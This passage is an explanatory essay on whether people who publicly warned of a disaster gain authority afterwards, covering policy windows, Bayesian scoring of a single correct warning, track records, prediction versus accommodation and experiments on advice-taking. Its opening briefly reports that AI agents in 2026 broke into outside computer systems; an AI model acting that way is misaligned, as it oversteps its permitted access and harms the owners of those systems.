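# Whether public warnings made before a disaster confer authority after it

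## What counts as a warning on record, and what authority after a disaster means

After most large disasters, journalists and investigators find people who had predicted them. Economists wrote about the risks in mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis, officials wrote about al-Qaeda before the 11 September 2001 attacks, and epidemiologists expected a pandemic years before COVID-19. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into outside computer systems, which provided a test of predictions that AI researchers had published.

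People have long given two answers to whether those who warn of a disaster gain influence when they prove right. One is that they get a hearing the next time. The other is that they are still ignored, like Cassandra in Greek myth, whose prophecies came true although nobody believed them. Anecdotes support both answers. Choosing between them requires defining what counts as a warning, what the person who gave it might gain, and whom to compare that person with.

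### What makes a warning checkable

A *warning on record* is a dated statement, made before the event and checkable later, that a certain kind of disaster is coming or likely. The person or group that made it is a *warner*. The warning is a *hit* if the event follows and a *false alarm* if it doesn't. A person's *track record* is all their checkable predictions, including the wrong ones.

The date matters because people remember their own expectations badly. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. According to *Hindsight bias* (2012), this happens because people selectively recall whatever fits the outcome, assume it was likely because it is easy to explain, and want to see the world as orderly and to avoid blame. Warners are as prone to the bias as anyone, and so are colleagues who remember hearing the warning in conversation.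 The bias also leads people to settle on one explanation of the past and neglect other reasonable ones, so a warner who gave that explanation may seem more right than the evidence supports.

The statement also has to be a warning. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016), an article on conflict prevention, distinguishes warnings from signs and indications. A report that the river is high is a sign, and it becomes a warning when someone adds that the town is likely to flood.

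Past that minimum, warnings differ in how much they specify. Suppose that an invented dam engineer, Vera Holt, says one of the following, each adding something to the one before:

- "We neglect our dams and we will pay for it." This names no kind of event and hardly counts as a warning on record.
- "One of our large earth dams will fail." Now there is a kind of event.
- "It will fail because water is eating away the soil under the spillway." This adds a mechanism.
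- "It will happen within ten years." This adds a time.
- "I put the chance at one in five." This adds a probability.
- "If the pressure gauges under the spillways stay steady for the next five years, I have the cause wrong." This adds something that would count against her.

Seismologists, who regularly face claimed predictions, have written standards for most of these items. In the National Academies' *What Constitutes an Earthquake Prediction?*, a US panel wrote in 1976 that a prediction must give a magnitude range, an area and a time interval precisely enough for others to judge readily whether it succeeded, and that it should come with a confidence level. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, on its page *Earthquake Prediction*, also asks for the reason behind a prediction, which is close to asking for a mechanism.

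Vague warnings are easy to count as correct afterward. The US Geological Survey describes how self-declared predictors claim success when an earthquake remotely fits what they said, even if the place, date or size was far off. The same can happen with other disasters. For example, someone who expected a financial crisis to start in government debt can claim to have predicted one that started in mortgages. Getting the cause right matters especially for authority, because the remedy depends on it. If Holt's dam collapses in an earthquake, she predicted the collapse but not its cause, so she has no special claim to redesign the spillways.

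Warners seem to leave the time open more often than any other detail, judging from the cases people remember. Before the earthquake that struck Turkey and Syria in February 2023, Frank Hoogerbeets, who studies planetary alignments, wrote on Twitter that a quake would hit "sooner or later". As WUSF (2023) reported, that falls well short of giving a date. The seismologist Susan Hough added that nobody has yet established a track record of reliable earthquake predictions. His tweet was a low-grade warning on record, but it still drew attention.

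A warning with a low grade can still be useful. The 1976 panel thought a forecast as broad as "within 25 years" could justify better building codes and land-use planning. It also observed that California would almost certainly have a great earthquake within one or two centuries, and that people were leaving much undone because they felt no urgency over so wide an interval. Proctor (2024), in a monograph on the vocabulary of US intelligence, distinguishes exploratory warning, which surveys changing threats to guide strategy and spending, from transition warning, which monitors a specific threat so that officials can act on a plan. "A pandemic will come" is an exploratory warning, and "this virus is spreading between people" is a transition warning. Broad warnings can be more useful than specific ones for planning, but they contain much less that an observer can score.

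Ordinary language makes probability the vaguest part of a warning. *How Much Better Can We Get* (Tetlock, 2016) lists the range of numbers that common phrases cover: "it could happen" runs from 2% to 56%, and "it's a real possibility" from 22% to 89%. A warner who uses either phrase can claim foresight if the event happens and caution if it does not. *Value of Precision* (2017) took 888,328 geopolitical forecasts that people had made as numbers and grouped them into bands that match everyday expressions, including expressions recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

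Scoring also needs rules fixed in advance. Jackson (1996), in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, would require forecasters to state the probabilities for each interval of time, space and magnitude beforehand, and would allow no adjustments or arbitrary decisions during the test. He notes that validating a method may take decades. Validating warnings of rare catastrophes is harder still, since the event may happen once or never. *Improving judgments of existential risk* discusses getting around this by scoring people on nearer events that may be precursors of the large one. That helps only if the nearer events are precursors, which a warner's critics can always dispute.

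A *checkable prediction* specifies what will happen, by when and how likely it is. Probably few of the warnings that people recall after disasters meet this standard, but many still count as warnings on record and can earn their authors some credit.

### Public warnings and memos that surface later

Holt might have published her warning in a newspaper, or put it in a memo that only her superiors read until an inquiry released it after the collapse. Either would bear a date, and the memo may be more precise.

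Internal memos are a different kind of evidence from public warnings. Investigators read the files on the dam that failed, but not those on dams that still stand. If a large organisation's engineers write many worried memos, one of them is quite likely to fit the collapse, even if its author had no special foresight. Until someone counts the memos about dams that held, the one that fits mainly shows that certain managers had been warned, which bears more on their blame than on the author's judgment. Internal warners also have no public standing as warners before the disaster, so we can't compare their standing before and after it. We can make that comparison for Brooksley Born, the US regulator who publicly warned about derivatives a decade before the 2008 crisis.

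### What a warner can gain

"Authority" can mean five things here, and a warner may gain some without the others. *Attention* means that people quote, interview, honour or read the warner after the event. *Access* means that legislators, officials or investigators ask the warner to testify, brief, advise or investigate. *Office* means that the warner holds a post with power to decide. *Adoption* means that the warner's own proposal becomes law, rule or practice. *Deference* means that people believe the warner on the next question because the warner was right on the last.

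Suppose Holt publishes her article in 2019 and the dam fails in 2023. Newspapers reprint the article, her professional society gives her a medal, and a parliamentary inquiry hears her for two hours. The government then appoints a retired general to run a new dam authority, and parliament passes a law that pays for sirens in the towns downstream, not the drains under the spillways that Holt had asked for. A year later she warns that the levees on another river are weaker than they look. The ministry asks its own staff, who disagree with her, and drops the matter. A newspaper could correctly call Holt vindicated, but she has gained only attention and access, without office, influence over policy, or the ministry's trust in her later warnings.

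The gains come from different people, who give up different things to grant them. An editor who quotes Holt gives up a few lines, while a minister who appoints her gives up some power and takes on a subordinate known for criticising the ministry in public. Attention may therefore be common and office rare, but that is a guess about incentives and needs evidence.

The gains also don't have to arrive in order. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review of research on how ideas become policy, distinguishes "visible" promoters of a policy, such as lobbyists and advocates, from "hidden" ones, such as analysts and academics. A hidden promoter's proposal can be adopted while hardly anyone outside government knows the promoter's name. Adoption is also the hardest gain to credit to one person. Holt may have had no influence on a law that resembles her proposal if other engineers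 had asked for the same thing.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have an account of how a disaster could bring office and adoption within reach, which John Kingdon set out in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a book based on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described policymaking as three largely separate streams: problems competing for officials' attention, specialists' proposals, and politics, meaning the national mood, interest groups and the party balance. A *policy window* is a short period in which the three can be joined. Kingdon called the people who try to join them *policy entrepreneurs*.

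A disaster can open a policy window by drawing attention to a problem, and Kingdon called such a push a *focusing event*. He used the term broadly, to include a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who has studied the subject closely, narrowed it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports his 1997 definition, in which a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, harms a definable place or community or suggests future harm to it, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw.

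Timing favours people who already have a proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that officials' attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so someone must have prepared one beforehand. Many opportunities for policy change arise, but most pass before anyone uses them. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) describes how advocates then argue that the event would not have happened, or would have done less harm, if officials had adopted their measure. A warner can support that argument with a dated document, which ought to be an advantage.

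In the examples, having a proposal ready was more clearly an advantage than having foreseen the disaster. After the attacks of 2001, Congress quickly passed the USA Patriot Act, and according to Birkland, the political right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years. Specialists were also already familiar with most of the aviation security measures that Congress took up. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In these cases, people with finished proposals got them adopted whether or not they had predicted the event. On this theory, someone who had only given a warning would have little to offer when the window opened.

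Officials may also keep a warner at a distance. DeLeo and colleagues observe that claims that an event was unforeseeable are consistently influential, because they let the people responsible blame chance instead of human failure. Holt's 2019 article contradicts any such claim. The officials who most need her advice may be the ones her presence embarrasses, which could push her towards press attention and away from a post in the ministry. DeLeo and colleagues do not test that last step, which is an inference from the theory.

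Birkland has become less confident that disasters teach clear lessons. His early work implied that an event narrows the debate to its real causes. He now calls that account incomplete at best, because an event prompts many explanations, advocates attach their "pet solutions" to it, and only a fraction survive. Which ones survive depends partly on what institutions can do. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else, while Congress legislated mainly on two things within its reach, harsher penalties and money for school security. Someone who gave a warning could be right about the cause and still propose a remedy that the body they warned has no power to enact.

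Sometimes people disagree about whether the predicted disaster happened. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant and part of its fuel melted, but by most accounts nobody died. People who had warned of a meltdown could treat the accident as confirming their prediction, while the industry treated it as close to a refutation, presenting it as proof that its layered safety systems worked.

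Slow disasters fit the theory less well. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and that officials knew of it before the public did. Using data from 1995 to 2020, they estimated that rising case numbers increased the number of entries in the *Congressional Record*, and increased coverage in the *New York Times* far more. Congress passed eleven related laws between March and August 2020, but they dealt with relief and treatment, not with preventing another pandemic. The study covers only nine months of the pandemic, so it shows that attention rose early on without a matching effort at prevention, but not whether that changed in later years.

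### The comparison the question needs

Suppose that Holt testified once in the five years before 2019 and six times in the five years after the collapse. Some of her five extra invitations to testify would come from greater demand for all dam engineers after a collapse. If a colleague of the same rank who had never warned anyone went from one invitation to four, that demand would account for three of Holt's five. If a third engineer, who had warned just as loudly about a different dam that still stands, went from one to five, outspokenness would seem to account for one more. The last would then seem to be due to Holt having been right.

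Those invented figures illustrate the test, which compares the change in a warner's standing with the changes for similar people who did not warn and for people who warned of things that never happened. The first measurement has to come before the warning, not just before the disaster, because if colleagues shunned Holt from 2019 on, part of her later rise is only recovery. The people compared also have to be alike, which is hard to arrange because those who warn in public may already be better connected or more combative than those who do not.

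No single kind of evidence does all of this well.

| Kind of evidence | Standing before and after | Warners and silent peers | Hits and false alarms | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Yes, inside a model | Yes, inside a model | Yes, inside a model | How much deference a hit deserves |
| Experiments | Yes, over a short time | Yes, by random assignment | Yes, by random assignment | Deference, and stated willingness to consult |
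| Field data | Yes, for many people | Sometimes | Where someone has kept the misses | Mostly attention and access |
| Case histories | Yes, in detail | Rarely | Rarely | All four gains, and sometimes deference |

Experiments come nearest to a clean comparison, because a researcher can describe two experts who differ only in whether their warning came true. But experiments cannot test whether a correct warning leads to a ministerial post or a new law. Field data cover real careers, but the records seldom show who had warned. Birkland's *After Disaster*, for example, analyses counts of congressional witnesses before and after disasters, which sort witnesses by the interest they represent. Case histories can follow one person into office, but they have a selection problem that is hard to correct afterwards. Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism official, explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's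 *Cultivating Cassandras* that he and his coauthor R. P. Eddy started by noticing that investigations after disasters often turn up an ignored expert. A search that starts from disasters will find few people whose warnings did not come true.

One web search found no study that makes all the comparisons at once, though one may exist. Research on warnings tends to cover only the period before the event. For example, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) compares cases over time to explain why policymakers accept some warnings of war and ignore others, but it does not examine what warners gain after war breaks out.

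## How much one correct warning should raise trust in the person who gave it

Vera Holt, a fictional engineer, correctly warns that a dam will collapse. When she warns about the levees a year after the collapse, the ministry has to decide how much her earlier success should count. It can use probability theory to work this out if it estimates how often people with real insight would have given the first warning and how often people without it would have done the same. Her success should raise trust in her a great deal if people with insight would have given the warning much more often, leave it about the same if both groups would have given it about equally often, and lower it if people without insight would have given it more often.

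### Bayes' rule and a single hit

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. The *prior* is the probability before the evidence and the *posterior* is the probability after it. The formula calculates the posterior from the prior and two *likelihoods*, which are the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false.

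Suppose that some periods end in disaster while the rest stay quiet, and that there are two kinds of warner. One in five is discerning, and warns in 80% of the periods that end in disaster and 10% of the quiet ones. The others are habitual alarmists, who warn in 90% of periods of either kind. Now a disaster happens, and a certain person turns out to have warned of it. Let D stand for "this person is discerning", H for the hit, and the vertical bar for "given". Bayes' rule is then:

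P(D | H) = P(H | D) × P(D) / P(H)

The numerator is the chance that a person is discerning and gave the warning, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. P(H) is the chance that a person of either kind gave it, so it adds the alarmists' 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for a total of 0.88. The posterior is 0.16 / 0.88, or about 18%. The prior was 20%, so the correct warning has slightly lowered the chance that this person is discerning. Among 100 such people, 16 discerning ones and 72 alarmists can truthfully claim afterwards that they predicted the disaster.

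Now suppose that the same person also kept silent in one earlier period, which stayed quiet. Of the 16 discerning people, 90% would have done so, which leaves 14.4. Of the 72 alarmists, only 10% would have, which leaves 7.2. The chance that the person is discerning rises to 14.4 / 21.6, or about 67%. (This assumes that, for a person of a given kind, what they do in one period doesn't affect what they do in another.)

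The *likelihood ratio*, the first likelihood divided by the second, measures the strength of each piece of evidence by itself. Multiplying the odds that the person is discerning, which start here at 1 to 4, by this ratio gives the updated odds.

| What the person did | Discerning | Alarmist | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being discerning, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned, and disaster came | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 18% |
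| Warned, and nothing happened | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 3% |
| Kept silent, and disaster came | 20% | 10% | 2 | 33% |
| Kept silent, and nothing happened | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |

In this example, failing to warn of a disaster raises trust, because alarmists rarely keep quiet. This result depends on alarmists being the only alternative to discerning people. Suppose instead that the other four in five people are reticent and warn in only 2% of periods, whether or not a disaster follows. Out of 100 people, 16 discerning and 1.6 reticent ones will then have warned of the disaster, so one correct warning raises the chance that the warner is discerning from 20% to 91%.

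Most real groups contain both alarmists and reticent people. Suppose one person in five is discerning, two in five are alarmists and two in five are reticent. One correct warning raises the chance that the person who gave it is discerning from 20% to only 30%. If that person also stayed silent during a quiet period, the chance rises to 77%. The correct warning makes it very unlikely that the person is reticent, and the silence makes it much less likely that they are an alarmist. So the same dated warning should count for more from an engineer who has written one worried article in twenty years than from a columnist who writes one every month.

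A more specific warning also separates the groups better. Suppose the alarmists name a dam at random from a list of 50, while discerning engineers name the right one before half of the collapses they warn of. An alarmist then names the right dam 1.8% of the time and a discerning engineer 40% of the time, so naming the right dam once raises the chance that someone is discerning from 20% to about 85%. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes describes an extreme case in which a self-described psychic gives a stranger a long, precise list of predictions about the stranger's life, and all of them come true. This gives some support even to the bizarre hypothesis that she is clairvoyant.

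### What false alarms and silences contribute

People usually look up predictions only after a disaster, which leaves them with the first row of the table and, at most, the third. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated the effect of judging forecasters this way. They drew 10,000 values that varied around zero. One simulated forecaster knew part of what determined each value and forecast accordingly. Another, the "extremist", had the same information but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over all the cases, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. Over the highest 5% of values alone, the extremist's error was smaller, 1.61 against 2.12. Anyone who judged the two only on extreme events would have chosen the worse forecaster, a danger that the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang had pointed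 out in 2010.

Specialists also make the mistake of ignoring false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two recent studies that evaluated weather forecasts only for the times when an extreme event occurred. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this method also encourages exaggeration. Forecasters who expect to be evaluated only after a crisis do well to overstate the chance of one, since nobody checks the forecast if no crisis comes.

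Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. If a warner gives probabilities, this means taking, for example, all the years in which they put the chance of a crisis at 10% and checking whether a crisis came in about a tenth of them. If the warner gives no probabilities, it means collecting all their warnings and counting how many were followed by a disaster.

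A good record will usually contain many false alarms. Suppose disaster ends one period in twenty, and over 1,000 periods a discerning person warns before 40 of the 50 disasters and in 95 of the 950 quiet periods. That is more than two false alarms for each correct warning. This person differs from an alarmist in giving no warning in the other 855 quiet periods. A critic who lists the false alarms but ignores the quiet periods without a warning makes much the same mistake as an admirer who lists only the correct warnings.

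The same figures show how much to defer to a warner's next warning. If disasters occur in one period in twenty, a new warning from someone known to be discerning raises the estimated chance of disaster from 5% to about 30%. If the person has only one hit on record, and the rest of the population are alarmists, the new warning raises it to just under 6%. If the person also stayed silent in one period without a disaster, the new warning raises it to about 11%. A warner with that record deserves a hearing and perhaps an inspection of the levees, but hardly a large budget on their word alone.

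### Goldman's case for track records

The calculations assume that an outsider can tell which warnings were correct. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably believe one expert over another when the two disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, credentials and appraisals by third parties, signs of bias, and past track records. He thought track records might be the layperson's best source of evidence.

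Goldman argues that laypeople can judge an expert's track record because they can sometimes check a claim later that they couldn't check when it was made. This answers the objection that a layperson who could mark an expert's answers would not need the expert. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who repeatedly gets such claims right must have some knowledge or method that other people lack, and laypeople can infer this without understanding the method. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works out of tens of thousands.

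Disasters fit Goldman's argument in one respect, since anyone can see that a dam has collapsed. But Goldman's expert is right *repeatedly*, and someone who warns of rare catastrophes may have only one chance in a career. Goldman grants that laypeople can only occasionally find out the records of the experts in front of them; a juror, for instance, cannot research the expert witnesses in a trial. He adds that a few verified experts can vouch for others or train them, so a small number of good records can help laypeople identify more experts.

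Huang notes in *Track Records* that only a fraction of what scientists believe reaches print, and that even a public record can mislead. An outstanding scientist may be wrong more often because they take on only very hard questions, and experts may prefer to air their controversial opinions because the settled ones interest nobody. Warners are probably an extreme case of this selective publishing, since nobody publishes an article to say that a dam is fine, so the silences that matter so much in the table are rarely documented.

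Huang's main objection is that a group can become less accurate when everyone follows track records. In her simulation, scientists try to estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once per round, updates with some degree of error, and may average in the beliefs of the colleagues whose predictions have been best so far. Every record is public and correctly scored. These scientists ended up less accurate than scientists who worked alone in another version of the simulation, and being among the most trusted was a poorer guide to who was accurate. Huang attributes this to the group converging too early on the opinions of a few people. The model is simple, and it concerns experts who copy one another, not ministries choosing advisers. But it suggests a danger in a whole profession deferring to whoever predicted the last disaster, because one correct warning is a very short track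 record.

Some fields give experts little chance to develop good judgement. Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, summarises research in which experts beat novices at weather forecasting and chess, where they get direct feedback on their judgements, but generally not at long-term political forecasting, where they don't. Predicting rare disasters looks more like political forecasting, which lowers the prior in the calculation. If only one person in fifty is discerning and the rest are reticent, a correct warning raises the chance that the person who gave it is discerning to 45%, compared with 91% when one in five is discerning.

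Goldman's article also applies to groups that claim credit for the same correct warning. Suppose ten engineers warned about the dam, but nine did so because they had read Holt. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who would repeat whatever Holt said adds nothing, however reliable Holt is. After the collapse, the ten have only one independent correct warning among them, and the nine have shown at most that they chose a good source.

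### Predicting a disaster and explaining it afterwards

Suppose that after the collapse, a colleague who had never warned anyone publishes a report blaming water under the spillway, as Holt's article did beforehand. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether a prediction like Holt's deserves more belief than the same explanation given afterwards. *Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it (*accommodation*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later proposed that people who state a hypothesis in advance usually have some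 independent reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, gives the hypothesis its weight.

Patrick Maher revived the predictivist side with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin flips that show no pattern, recites them, and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 results before the first flip, also predicting heads for the last, and the first 99 prove right. Nearly everybody would trust the second person's final prediction more. Maher argues that 99 correct calls are strong evidence of a reliable method, because a guesser would have only a 1 in 2^99 chance of getting them all right. Someone who has given one correct warning is closer to a person who has called a single flip. If a method either always works or is no better than a coin toss, one correct call only doubles the odds that it works, so a chance of one in a thousand becomes about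 two in a thousand.

Marc Lange changed the coin-flip example so that the 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who called them in advance then has almost no advantage, since anyone who sees the sequence can continue it. If Lange is right, the timing of a warning should matter most to people who can't assess the explanation directly. An engineer who can examine the broken spillway has little need to know who first blamed the water, but a legislator who can't follow the engineering has more reason to ask.

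Others distrust accommodation, or building a theory around known facts, because it can distort the theory. Peter Lipton argued that people may bend an explanation to fit the facts without noticing. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober compared this to overfitting, in which a statistical model follows the accidents in its data so closely that it predicts new data badly. But they also held that when two people propose the same theory, how each arrived at it makes no further difference to how much we should believe it. John Worrall goes further in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, arguing that Maher has not shown any scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

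Most of this dispute is about how much to believe the theory, but a ministry deciding whether to consult Holt about levees also needs to know how much to believe her. The disputants disagree less about that. Many who deny that timing matters in itself accept that a successful prediction can be a sign of something that does matter. Barnes argues that it also supports the background beliefs from which the predictor reasoned. Holt's success is therefore some evidence that she understands how water weakens earthworks in general, and she will use that understanding on the levees too. Her colleague's report may explain the dam just as well, but it provides less evidence of that kind because the colleague already knew the outcome.

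However, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén has argued that data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated when a theory is fitted to them afterward than when it predicted them. Holt has a stake in the inquiry finding water under the spillway, which is a reason to hear her as a witness but have someone else take the measurements.

How strictly we should insist on prediction may also depend on the state of the field. *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* argues that economists who are not committed to orthodox theory should often demand correct forecasts, not just explanations of the past. By similar reasoning, a good explanation after the event is worth more in dam engineering, where engineers can test the mechanisms one by one, than in fields where several rival theories could each explain the event well.

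### Foreseeing a disaster and knowing what to do about it

Holt's article claimed that the dam would fail, that water under the spillway would be the cause, and that drains would prevent it. The collapse directly supports only the first claim. Suppose another engineer had warned just as early that the same dam would fail because of a cracked gate. Both engineers would have predicted the collapse, and it would give no reason to prefer one over the other, because each theory made it about equally likely. Only an investigation of the wreck could show which theory was better supported.

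How much a correct warning supports the warner's other claims depends on how closely those claims are connected to it. In his work on coin flips, Lange uses Nelson Goodman's idea of an *arbitrary conjunction*, a statement whose parts are so unconnected that confirming one lends no support to the others, such as "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number." If Holt inferred the collapse from rising water pressure under the spillway, the collapse supports her account of the cause. If she thought the dam would fail because it was old and added the water pressure as a guess, the collapse supports the water-pressure explanation much less. The same test applies to AI researchers who claim that one confirmed prediction supports their others.

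A correct warning is weaker evidence for the warner's remedy than for her account of the cause, because the remedy could fail even if she is right about the cause. Suppose the investigation leaves an 80% chance that Holt has the cause right, and that drains would work in 60% of the cases where she does. Then there is a 48% chance that her remedy works for her reasons, even though her warning has come true. Goldman gives an example of a direct test of a remedy, in which a mechanic says that a certain treatment will fix a car, applies it, and everyone sees the car run. To test drains in the same way, engineers would have to install them in many dams, leave others without them, and wait. Officials deciding what to do after a disaster therefore need advisers with a record of successful remedies, but a warner usually has only a record of correct prediction, like an astronomer's.

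Knowing a remedy also does not settle whether to adopt it. The money for drains could instead pay for sirens, or for moving the villages below the dam. Choosing among these takes judgements about cost, fairness and acceptable risk, and Holt may have strong opinions on these questions but has no track record. The exception is a warner who made a prediction about the remedy itself. An official who wrote that a certain rule would fail, and explained how, has made a claim about policy that can be checked. If that claim proves correct, it is better evidence of skill at designing rules than a correct warning of a disaster is.

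### Warnings that defeat themselves

The calculations so far assume that a warning does not affect whether the disaster happens. But people who heed a warning may prevent the disaster that would have proved it right. In the Bible, Jonah foretells the destruction of Nineveh, its people repent, and the city survives. Lerch and colleagues mention that marketing researchers had already used the term "forecaster's dilemma" in 1995 for a related problem, in which a forecast changes the outcome it describes, for example by influencing which products a firm develops.

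The discerning warner described earlier had 40 hits and 95 false alarms in 1,000 periods. If officials act on half of the warnings and their action always prevents the disaster, observers will see 20 hits and 115 apparent false alarms. The share of warnings followed by a disaster falls from 30% to 15%, although the warner's judgement has not changed. A warner whom officials heed will therefore look less accurate than an equally good one whom they ignore.

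Finding after a disaster that officials ignored someone who predicted it is weak evidence that officials usually ignore warnings. In the example, officials had ignored every warning that became a hit. If they acted on nine warnings in ten, only four hits would remain, and officials would have ignored all four of those warnings too. In practice, officials sometimes act but do too little, so some real hits follow warnings that were partly heeded.

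A warning can also cause the event it predicts, as when a prominent investor predicts that a bank will fail and depositors bring it down by withdrawing their money. The correct prediction shows that people listen to the investor, but it may be only weak evidence that the investor is a good judge of banks.

An alarmist can exploit this by claiming that the warning prevented every disaster that didn't happen. Stating the condition in advance helps somewhat. If Holt writes that the dam will fail unless someone drains the spillway, and the ministry drains it, the dam's survival neither confirms nor refutes her. Crews installing the drains may still be able to look for the cavities she said the water was making, and engineers may be able to compare the treated dams with similar ones that the ministry left alone. An inquiry rarely has a reason to look at either kind of evidence when no dam has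 fallen.

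## Experiments on how people judge those who turned out to be right

Bayes' rule sets a standard for how much a correct warning should raise trust in the person who gave it. Psychologists have tested how people respond in practice when someone proves right or wrong, but hardly ever with a warning of disaster. Their participants judged advisers, witnesses, doctors and bearers of bad news, so applying the results to Vera Holt, the invented dam engineer, takes some inference. (Denrell and Fang's two laboratory experiments measured something else, the accuracy of people who predict extreme outcomes.)

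### How people weigh advice, and how advisers lose a reputation

In a common design, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight they gave the advice is the share of the gap between the first two estimates that they moved. If the ministry puts the chance of a levee failure at 10%, hears Holt say 50% and settles on 18%, it has moved a fifth of the way towards her estimate, a weight of 20%.

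*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people give to advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. Participants gave advice less weight than their own opinion. They also formed a view of an adviser quickly and then revised it unevenly. Yaniv and Kleinberger conclude that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

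If that asymmetry holds for warners, each false alarm lowers trust more than each hit raises it. Even the discerning warner described earlier would then steadily lose trust, having had more than two false alarms for each hit. But the audience would have to notice the false alarms, so the asymmetry probably does most harm to warners whose false alarms made the news.

Giving little weight to advice may also be more sensible than it looks in the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a thesis on advice-taking, accepts that participants would usually earn more if they took more advice, but notes that trusting too easily can do them serious harm outside the experiment. A ministry that gives Holt a weight of 20% might be biased towards its own staff, or it might have dealt with many engineers who were confident and wrong.

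Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) modelled an adviser who may be biased and who learns more over time, then tested the model in experiments. People distrusted advisers who repeated their advice, because that suggested bias, and advisers who changed it, because that suggested they knew little. In the model, people with no information of their own always follow the advice, but participants in that position sometimes rejected it. When participants had their own information, their distrust did no harm overall, because it led them to reject incorrect advice. They followed advice much more readily when it came from an algorithm.

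Holt is in this position between 2019 and the collapse. If she repeats her warning every year, she looks like a campaigner, and if she changes "within ten years" to "within twenty", she looks unsure of her subject. The collapse should make her look less like a campaigner because it gives people another explanation for her persistence, but the experiments do not test this.

### Confident witnesses whose errors come to light

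In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found in two experiments that an error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail. In the second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting testimony about a car accident from one confident and one uncertain witness. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible, The Psychologist reported.

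The researchers favour an explanation based on *calibration*, meaning how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses to an accident and found that neither confidence nor accuracy explained credibility by itself. Without other information, people take confidence as a sign that someone is probably right, but they rely on evidence of calibration instead once they have it.

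Suppose Holt put the chance of a collapse at one in five and a newspaper columnist called it certain. If the dam still stands ten years later, these results suggest that the columnist will lose more credibility than Holt. If it collapses, the public learns that both were right to worry, but probably learns nothing about the columnist's other predictions. Readers are then in the same position as the participants before they heard about the errors, when they found the confident witness more credible. The columnist may therefore gain more credibility from the disaster than Holt, at least until somebody publishes the columnist's failed predictions.

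A warner can also be wrong for good reasons. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) describe an eyewitness who had good grounds for confidently identifying the wrong passenger in a car, and contrast him with one who had none. Holt would resemble the first witness if the pressure under the spillway was dangerous and the dam survived only because a drought lowered the reservoir. MacCoun and colleagues say that credibility depends on whether people were justified in what they believed, so Holt ought to keep most of hers. However, her audience would need to see the pressure readings, and few people read an engineer's data about a dam that held.

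### Political agreement against accuracy

A person who warns of a disaster has usually contradicted many of the people who will later judge the warning. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study in which participants judged the prospects of financial assets while watching another person do the same, and then learned the true values. They gave the other person considerable credit for correct judgements they had agreed with, but almost none for those they had disagreed with. If people treat warners the same way, those who dismissed Holt in 2019, some of whom run the ministry, will be the slowest to raise their opinion of her.

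Marks and colleagues tested whether political agreement also affects how people judge ability in an unrelated task. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", and between shapes they said whether they agreed with various political statements. After each answer they saw the answer of one of four "sources", which they believed were earlier participants but were really algorithms. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, which is chance. No rule determined which shapes were blaps, so nobody could learn to do the task well.

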